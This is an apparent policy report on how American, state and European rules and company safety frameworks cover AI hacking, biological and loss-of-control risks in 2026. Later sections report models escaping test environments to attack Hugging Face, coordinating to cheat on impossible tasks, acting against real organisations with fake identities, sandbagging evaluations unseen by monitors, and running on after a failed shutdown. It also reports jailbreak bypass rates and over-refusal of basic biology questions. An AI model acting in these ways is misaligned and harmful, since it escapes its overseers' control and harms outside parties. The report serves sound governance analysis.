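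If that reading holds, a developer following the Code should finish its full assessment before staff start using such a system. A company could contest this, because a recital explains a law and does not normally create duties by itself. The Code partly avoids the problem by having developers run lighter tests throughout development and continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Ansari, citing earlier legal research, concludes that the Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has properly worked out how the duties apply there.

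California directly requires a large developer's policy to cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must review its assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. New models arrive every few weeks, so staff could use one for most of its working life before the office received a summary.

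Incident reports are due sooner but cover few events. A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and one in New York will have 72 hours. In both states, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to undermine the developer's controls outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that escaped from a company's systems and copied a few files might meet neither condition.

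New York adds a form of registration. From January, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a covered model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts. The developer does not have to disclose anything about what the model can do, although the new state office can write rules that require more.

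### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, may fill some of the gap in biology. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements it made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, give it access to major new models before and after release. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Because "major new model" is a rough, general criterion, CAISI could test the biologically dangerous chatbot in the example above whatever its hacking score, if its developer had an agreement.

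CAISI has tested for more than hacking. In 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological and cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This is good evidence that biology falls within CAISI's remit, but weaker evidence of what it tests on each model in 2026, particularly since the White House curbed the unit in June. The department's examples do not include loss of control, though tests of AI development have some bearing on it.

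The agreements are also a weak substitute for a rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company. A developer can decline to sign one. A finding by CAISI about biological risk would also not bring a model under Executive Order 14409.

A finding about hacking would be easier to act on than one about a pathogen. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) described how CAISI could pass a hacking finding to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If the agency's director judged that a significant incident was imminent, the agency could draw on an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments and companies prepare. They did not propose a biological equivalent. A health agency could presumably respond to a warning about a pathogen, but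 it would need its own authority and money, and protecting a vulnerable population is harder than patching software.

Ball and Frazier favoured voluntary testing partly because they doubted that the president could require anything stronger. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. They thought the act's powers to gather information were a poor basis for forcing a company to hand over a model. Requiring reports, as Biden did, is a smaller step, but a president who wanted compulsory testing for several dangers might well need Congress to authorise it.

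### Secret thresholds and confidential reports

The effect of Executive Order 14409 depends heavily on its secret threshold, which could be low or high under the order's wording. If it is low, the hacking test would pick out much the same models as a compute cutoff, and the biological chatbot could get a government review after all. If it is high, the order might cover only a few models with exceptional hacking ability.

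The voluntary part is just as hard to judge from the text. A company might submit every model to stay on good terms with officials, or only those it expects to pass. Testers with 30 days of access might check for biological dangers out of professional habit, or might lack the specialists to do so.

Outsiders can see more under the binding rules, but not everything. A Californian developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It sends its summaries on internal use to the state confidentially, and the public cannot obtain them through public-records requests. European developers that follow the Code send their detailed model reports to the Commission's AI Office.

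The two state laws require some reporting on how they work. California's emergency office must produce anonymised reports on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027, and New York's new office must do the same from 2028.

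## What laboratories test and what they guard against

California and New York let large developers set their own capability thresholds, so the effect of both laws depends partly on documents that the developers write themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. A system card is a report published with a model that describes its test results and safeguards. The multitask model suggests that the American hacking trigger might be shifting laboratories' effort away from other dangers. If it is, these documents should show signs of the shift.

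### The dangers in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up the research that produces better models. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

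In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It rates a model Critical if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering itself using laboratory equipment. OpenAI has a separate trigger for each of three domains, and a model that crosses any one of them gets extra safeguards.

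OpenAI's safety framework rates models in three categories, none of which is for nuclear weapons, persuasion or loss of control. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, but in November it was still rating new models in the same three categories.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had a longer list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The manipulation category covers models that people could use to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said its tests for manipulation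 included studies with human participants.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 17, more than six weeks before Trump signed the cyber order. It adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains, alongside the existing critical levels, according to an update to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company also merged misalignment with machine-learning research. It describes the new levels as an improvement but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

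Anthropic has moved away from a pure system of triggers. Its early policies defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, with rules for their outside review. An appendix contains notes on the old safety levels.

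*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. The counts below are based on its list of the dangers in each framework. A danger counts if METR's entry for a company names it or an obvious part of it. For example, "biochemical weaponization" counts as both biological and chemical, and malware counts as cyber.

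| Danger | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 |
| Chemical weapons | 9 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 6 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, including misalignment and self-replication | 5 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 |

The count for loss of control includes Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" category, which is a borderline case. Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA were the two companies with a persuasion category.

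Company policies already covered cyber as often as biology about six months before the order. The dangers they most often left out were persuasion and loss of control, and the order cannot explain those omissions because it came later.

### OpenAI's tests in September 2026

System cards are better evidence of what a company tested than frameworks, which are promises. OpenAI's cards suit a comparison over time because the company explains which tests it has dropped and why. But OpenAI is only one company, and its year was unusual. In July, during a cyber evaluation, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

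In these counts, one evaluation is a test that OpenAI names and scores separately when rating a model in a Tracked Category. Tests that OpenAI was retiring are excluded, and outside testers are listed separately. Tests of refusals and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) count as measurements of safeguards. The totals are only a rough guide to effort because tests vary in size; one cyber test has 869 challenges and one biology test has 60 questions.

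OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September 3, gives these results for the company's most capable model at the time:

| Domain | OpenAI's own evaluations | Outside tester of capabilities | Form of threshold | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 8: four for High, four for Critical | SecureBio | A score on each test | High |
| Chemical | None separate from biology | None named | Inferred from the biology tests | High |
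| Cyber | 6 automated, plus supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system | Irregular, a security company | A written description of what the model can do | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | 5 | None named | An indicative score on at least one test | Below High |

The four High tests for biology cover laboratory work, especially the practical knowledge that people usually learn at the bench. OpenAI set most of the thresholds by testing human experts. For example, the threshold on 322 virology questions was 31 percent, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored 56 percent on those questions and passed three of the four thresholds overall.

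One of those passes depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. In a test of 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra answered 63 percent correctly, below the 80 percent threshold. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90 percent.

Astra fell short on all four Critical tests, which involve predicting the results of biological experiments. OpenAI introduced three of these tests with this model. It admitted that their thresholds were hard to set, and based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests use stand-ins for dangerous work, such as viruses that infect only bacteria.

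OpenAI prioritized biology because a biological attack could be more severe, and it used the biology results as indicators for the whole category instead of running separate chemical tests. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology could therefore get too low a rating. A trigger based on hacking ability has the same weakness on a larger scale, since it could miss dangerous ability in biology, a separate category.

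**Cyber.** Hacking is not always as easy to measure as Section 2 suggests. Testers can see whether a model broke into a system, but they must use judgement to decide whether it has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many".

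The evidence for Astra was strong but mixed. In OpenAI's laboratory, the model took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser. Experts then found this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

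OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. That seems reasonable given its own experts' results, although a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular's results instead.

**AI self-improvement.** Astra did well on several research tasks, including fixing 78 percent of a set of real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, but OpenAI still rated it below High. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November and became the first model OpenAI released at that level (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

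### What changed after the spring

By September, OpenAI had retired the two cyber tests it had used to judge whether a model reached High, because recent models scored too well for the results to be informative. It had also dropped a third test mentioned in earlier cards. Six automated tests replaced them, though at least two were already in use for GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer.

OpenAI changed its biology tests less than its cyber tests. It kept the four biology tests for the High threshold, but warned that two were probably close to useless because models scored so well on them. It retired two of its three tests for the Critical threshold and added three new ones. By this count, biology went from seven tests to eight, and cyber from at least two to six.

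OpenAI also replaced tests of AI self-improvement in the summer, for similar reasons, so this change is only weak evidence of a shift toward cyber. Old tests become uninformative as models improve, whatever the government does. Less attention to biology would be stronger evidence of a shift, but there is little sign of that.

In October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for life sciences research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological tests, but only one heading each for cyber and AI self-improvement. A rule that selects models for review based on their hacking ability would be a poor way to pick out a model like this, yet OpenAI focused its testing on biological risk, the danger most relevant to the model.

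The November card added more biology tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, singled out two, of whether the model can predict the results of unpublished experiments and whether it can invent new methods in computational biology. A third, from the company Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without safeguards would come up with new biological threats, and they judged it weak at this.

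These additions are exploratory, and the laboratory simulation has no threshold yet, so a high score would not automatically lead to a stronger safeguard. In all three categories, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations that decide a rating from "additional informational assessments". A count of tests would not show which ones decide the rating.

### Loss of control

OpenAI was testing for some kinds of misbehaviour before the spring of 2026. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) included a section on deception among the basic safety evaluations. The September card went much further, adding a suite of tests on whether models respect restrictions and stay within their assigned task.

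OpenAI developed one of these tests in response to the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never tried. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test around a failure it already knew about.

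OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to deliberately do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had not seen the model do this as effectively unprompted, and most of the evidence came from tests in which people told it to evade oversight. Even so, if a model can hide its ability, a low score in any domain, including biology and cyber, is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

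OpenAI has no Tracked Category for loss of control, and therefore no separate threshold for it. Instead, the company treats unauthorised action by a model as one of two ways that a Critical cyber model could cause harm, along with misuse by people. This gives some protection against loss of control, but only once a model is good enough at hacking. A model that could undermine its developer by manipulating staff or sabotaging research might not reach the cyber threshold, although the AI self-improvement category could catch some of these cases.

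### Filters and verified users

OpenAI's strongest protections against misuse cover biology and chemistry, which it treats as one area, and cyber. In both areas, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns the subject. If it does, a second model that can reason about the content blocks any response it rates too dangerous. OpenAI also watches for accounts with a pattern of risky requests and can restrict or ban them.

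Each area has a separate programme for verified users whose legitimate work would otherwise trigger the filters. Trusted Access for Biology Research is for organisations, while the cyber programme also accepts individuals. Verified users still cannot get help with the most dangerous requests.

A statement about how well Astra's cyber safeguards work has to specify which users it covers, because access makes a large difference. Security researchers often write a small working attack to prove that a flaw is real. According to the September card, Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92 percent with verified access. The gap between the two rates also shows how much useful defensive work the ordinary safeguards block.

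AI self-improvement had no comparable filter or access programme in September, when no released model had reached High. Designing one would be hard, because an ordinary customer who uses a model to debug machine-learning code is doing much the same thing as a researcher building a dangerous successor. OpenAI addressed self-improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra with heightened monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz thought these were worth something but did not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

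OpenAI also added a monitor to the released version of Astra that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. With some exceptions, it checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and it can pause or end a conversation. Constantin said the company's new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing.

Safeguards added because of one kind of risk can protect against others if they are general, as some of OpenAI's were. Because of GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI encrypted the model's files, tightened access to them and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use the model. Encryption and tighter access also make it harder to steal a model that is dangerous in biology. Mowshowitz doubted that Astra deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not sure, and would have worried more if the model had not already been rated Critical in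 cyber.

### Comparing safeguards across domains

OpenAI tested how often its models refused dangerous requests after an automated attacker had disguised them. These results are for the models alone, without the filters that protect the public versions:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
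| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The earlier model's low scores are to be expected, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat earlier models. The biology and cyber prompts also differ, so we can't conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times better protected against hacking than against biological misuse. The change within each row is more informative. Biology improved more than cyber, although cyber was the release's main safety concern. OpenAI attributes the gains to improved robustness training, which it used in both areas. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so the gains are probably not just memorisation.

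OpenAI did not report a separate chemical result in this test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, does measure chemical misuse separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Its figures for three models released in November are:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
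| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three did slightly better on chemistry than on biology. A small chance per attempt can still be a problem when an attacker can try many times, although later attempts are not independent of earlier ones and a company may ban the account.

Gray Swan has no comparable figure for cyber risk. Its four catastrophic risk areas are chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it lists security under general risks. So one of the main public comparisons of safeguards does not count the danger that the American government singled out as catastrophic. This may be because much legitimate security work looks like an attack, which makes it hard to define a request that every model should refuse. Anyone comparing protections against cyber misuse therefore has to rely more on the developers' own tests,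 which differ from company to company.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose capabilities index appears in section 2, has tested several OpenAI models before their release. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access to the model on October 26, about three weeks before the public release on November 17. It tested versions with different safeguards, including one without any biological safeguards.

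The model's results in biology were mixed compared with GPT-6 Astra's. It scored about 61 percent on a virology test, about three points above Astra, while human experts averaged about 22 percent. It did slightly better on a test about human pathogens and worse on two other tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio excludes refused questions from these scores, so they measure the model's knowledge, not how much help an ordinary user would get.

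The most important finding concerned safeguards. SecureBio tests whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the outer filters switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this test, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent.

SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout because their outer filters caught the requests. An ordinary user therefore would not have got this help from the early version either. SecureBio explains that the inner layer still matters because an attacker might get past the filters or a company might switch them off for trusted users.

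A hacking test would not find this kind of problem. An outside biology tester found this one within days, and OpenAI fixed it before release, though no federal rule required either of them to look. The case also shows that safeguards can get worse from one model to the next while capabilities barely change. A government that used only capability scores, in any domain, to decide which models to review could miss a failure like this.

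However, the arrangement depended on OpenAI's willingness to invite SecureBio and act on the result.

### Whether the order caused the shift

OpenAI clearly did more about cyber in the autumn of 2026 than it had a year earlier. The order is one possible cause, but the dates point to others:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI turns on High safeguards for biology and chemistry as a precaution |
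| February 2026 | OpenAI releases its first model with a High cyber rating |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos |
| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI publishes a document matching its practices to Californian and European rules |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs the cyber order |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces that Astra may be Critical in cyber; the White House finishes its framework |
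| September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra with a Critical cyber rating |

OpenAI applied its High safeguards to biology first. It did so when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This gave the company a system of filters that it could extend to another danger.

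The extension to cyber also began before the order. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, High for cyber in February. ARI, an American policy group, says critics accused the company of releasing the model without some of the safeguards this rating required. In March OpenAI applied its cyber protections to a general-purpose model, according to a summary of the *GPT-5.4 System Card*. By the summer, it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cyber and biology.

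Models also became much better at hacking during the year. ARI reports that Anthropic's chief science officer attributed Mythos's skill to general improvement rather than special training. If that is right, other laboratories trying to build better models would have run into the same danger at about the same time, and their own frameworks would have required them to respond.

OpenAI's accounts of its decisions support this explanation. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company based its announcement on internal test results from the previous few days and experts' assessments. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that had underscored the growing risks. *Path to Astra*, which explains the release decision, does not mention the order.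 Companies have reasons to present safety work as their own idea, so these accounts are only moderate evidence.

State and European duties are harder to rule out as an influence. OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework as explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European Code of Practice. But GovAI points out that company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, so a company may comply with a law largely by continuing its existing practices.

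We can partly test whether the European Code was the main cause of OpenAI's changes, because the Code also covers manipulation and loss of control. If it were the main cause, one would expect new work on manipulation too, but the Tracked Categories still did not include manipulation in November. The new work on loss of control fits the Code, but the Hugging Face incident explains it at least as well.

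The order therefore looks like a minor cause at most, but it could have affected things that system cards do not show, such as how much computing power a company gives each team or which models it submits to the government.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

The government's framework reportedly excludes open models, which offers a way to test this. A researcher could match closed and open models with similar hacking ability, from developers large enough to fall under the Californian and European rules, and compare how the developers' safety work changed after June 2026.

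Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers of closed models raised the share of their testing budget spent on cyber from 30 percent in the spring to 50 percent in the autumn, while developers of comparable open models raised theirs from 30 percent to 45 percent. Better hacking ability and the other laws would have affected both groups, so they could explain the 15-point rise both groups share. The order could explain the remaining five points.

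The researcher would then have to check whether the closed developers cut other work. If their biology budgets also grew, the order would have added cyber work without taking anything from biology. If biology budgets shrank for closed models but not for open ones, that would be good evidence of the harm that critics of a narrow trigger worry about.

The comparison has weaknesses. Developers of open models cannot rely on filters that users can remove, so they may respond differently to the same danger. Companies also knew in May that an order was coming and could have changed their plans early. OpenAI would distort the result, since the Hugging Face incident gave it a reason the others lacked to spend more on cyber, so it would be sensible to run the analysis with and without OpenAI.

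Because officials know the secret threshold, they could make a better comparison, between models that scored just above it and models that scored just below. These models would have nearly equal hacking ability and face the same state and European rules, so a sudden difference in how developers treated them would probably be due to the designation. But only a few new frontier models appear each month, so collecting enough cases might take a long time, and a developer that guessed the threshold could aim to stay under it.

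Both comparisons need figures on staff time and computing budgets, broken down by danger and by month. System cards do not include these figures. The number of tests in a card is a poor substitute, because a test that took an afternoon counts the same as one that took months.

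## Incidents and delayed releases of 2026, checked against a cyber trigger

In the summer and early autumn of 2026, the US government forced one company's newest models offline and delayed another's. AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests, and OpenAI paused work on its strongest models and cancelled a release. If hacking ability is a good basis for choosing which models to examine, a cyber trigger should have covered the models involved in these events early enough to make a difference.

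The order's threshold is secret, so we can only guess whether a model would have crossed it, based on what is known about the model's hacking ability. Officials did not finish the framework until about the end of July, so for earlier cases the table assumes that the framework and its 30-day access period already applied.

| Case | Danger | Would a cyber trigger have covered the model? | In time? | Who acted |
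|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Users getting past the safeguards on a very capable hacking model | Almost certainly | Yes, but officials already had early access | Amazon, the Commerce Department, Anthropic |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6, June and July | Unspecified security concerns | Probably | Yes | The administration, OpenAI |
| Attacks during tests, disclosed in July and August | Models attacking real organisations without instructions to do so | Probably | Not for models still in development | The developers and a British government tester |
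| OpenAI's long-running internal model, disclosed in July | Unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed | Unknown | No | OpenAI |
| Escape on September 20 | A model in training reaching the internet | Probably | No | OpenAI |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and exceeding the assigned task | Probably | Perhaps, but a hacking test does not measure either | OpenAI |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

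Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one.

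On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department's letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

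The department relied on export rules, not the June order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain. The department's letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreign national. It is also doubtful that answering a user's prompt counts as exporting a model, because the user never sees the model's code or weights.

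A cyber trigger would almost certainly have covered the model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. But coverage would have added little, because the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Officials had also tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The order gives officials no power to stop a release, so it would not have helped them secure a pause.

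The dispute was about safeguards. With its safeguards off, Fable 5 would get the same hacking score as Mythos 5, so the score could not show whether Fable 5 was safe for the public. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* also found that older, open and Chinese models already had these abilities. By Anthropic's account, even the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that the original safeguards were extremely strong.

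The bypass therefore looks minor, and withdrawing a widely used product for almost three weeks looks like the second error in Section 1, catching a harmless model. The government had some reason for caution, because one successful bypass can be a sign of others. An official quoted by Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. But Transformer objected that officials had acted without formal tests or agreed thresholds, and only after customers had started using the model.

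Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how hard it is to find. A government could set a threshold on this kind of score as well as on hacking ability.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often too. After Fable 5 returned, users complained that it would not answer basic biology questions, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts. Anthropic was evidently guarding against biological misuse as well, although the government's complaint was about hacking.

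### GPT-5.6

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration had asked for a staggered release and was approving access customer by customer. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to a news report cited by the Center for American Progress.

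Of the six cases, this one most closely matches the process in the order. OpenAI rated the model High for hacking, the government saw its capabilities before the launch, and trusted partners got access before the public. It is less clear whether the order was the reason. OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor to withdraw its models, which probably made a request hard to refuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later described working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by GovConWire. His wording fits a licensing system, which the order says it does not create.

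The government may already have been treating GPT-5.6 as a covered model. The earliest of the withheld messages about partners for "a covered model" is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview. But it could equally be about Mythos 5, which some organisations got back on June 26.

This case shows that officials can act in time to delay a release. It is weak evidence that the 12-day delay made anyone safer, because the public accounts identify no particular danger that it averted. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 High in biology, but the order would not have treated that as a reason to examine the model.

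### Attacks during testing

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability but had not told them to target Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds joined the attack.

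CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a timeline that shows warning signs weeks before the July attack. Models in training were given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they used shared systems to coordinate cheating. OpenAI noticed only when this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

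Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's models did so without breaking out of their testing environment, because someone had given them internet access by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

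On July 28, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking evaluation. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. One agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI did not think anyone had been harmed, and could not be sure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

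A cyber trigger would probably have covered most of these models. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are strong at hacking, and OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown flaw to escape. The main problem was timing, because the order does not apply to a model that a developer is still testing for its own purposes.

OpenAI had also concentrated its protections in the wrong place, on its public products. According to OpenAI, its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on those products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Inside the company, monitoring covered the uses OpenAI considered riskiest but not every training run or test in which a model had tools, as it acknowledged in August. A rule tied to release would have strengthened the public safeguards, which were already working.

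The British case is different because Anthropic and OpenAI had already released both models, after the US government took part in reviewing them. Officials may have looked for this kind of behaviour, but their reviews did not prevent it. However, AISI's test was unlike ordinary use because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the filters that block hacking, and set nearly impossible tasks.

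A cyber trigger could increase the number of incidents like these. Testing how well a model hacks requires letting it try, usually with some safeguards off, and both the Hugging Face attack and the AISI incident began with such a test. A government that requires more hacking tests should therefore also set rules for running them. AISI's lessons would be a reasonable start. It now wants testers to justify any internet access, watch tests as they run, block actions outside the task, and design each test on the assumption that the model may exceed its instructions.

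### Two problems inside OpenAI

OpenAI also had trouble with a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company reported in July that, during limited internal use, staff had seen unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored access.

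We can't tell whether the model would have crossed the threshold, because neither its achievement in mathematics nor OpenAI's short account shows how good it was at hacking. Even if it had, an official would have needed access to the model during internal use and a test of its behaviour over long tasks, and the order provides for neither.

The second problem came on September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced stronger controls. A model in training was doing a search task with a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

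OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model could reach it, and although monitoring worked as assumed, it was of little use without a working shutdown. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on October 1. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

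The model's few questions to a chatbot did little harm, but the escape matters because the same gap could have let a model do something worse, and because it happened during a search task. In August, OpenAI had reserved its strictest security for work involving Astra or specialised cyber models and for other cyber-related work. That rule had some of the weakness of a single-domain trigger, because a model can misuse internet access during any task.

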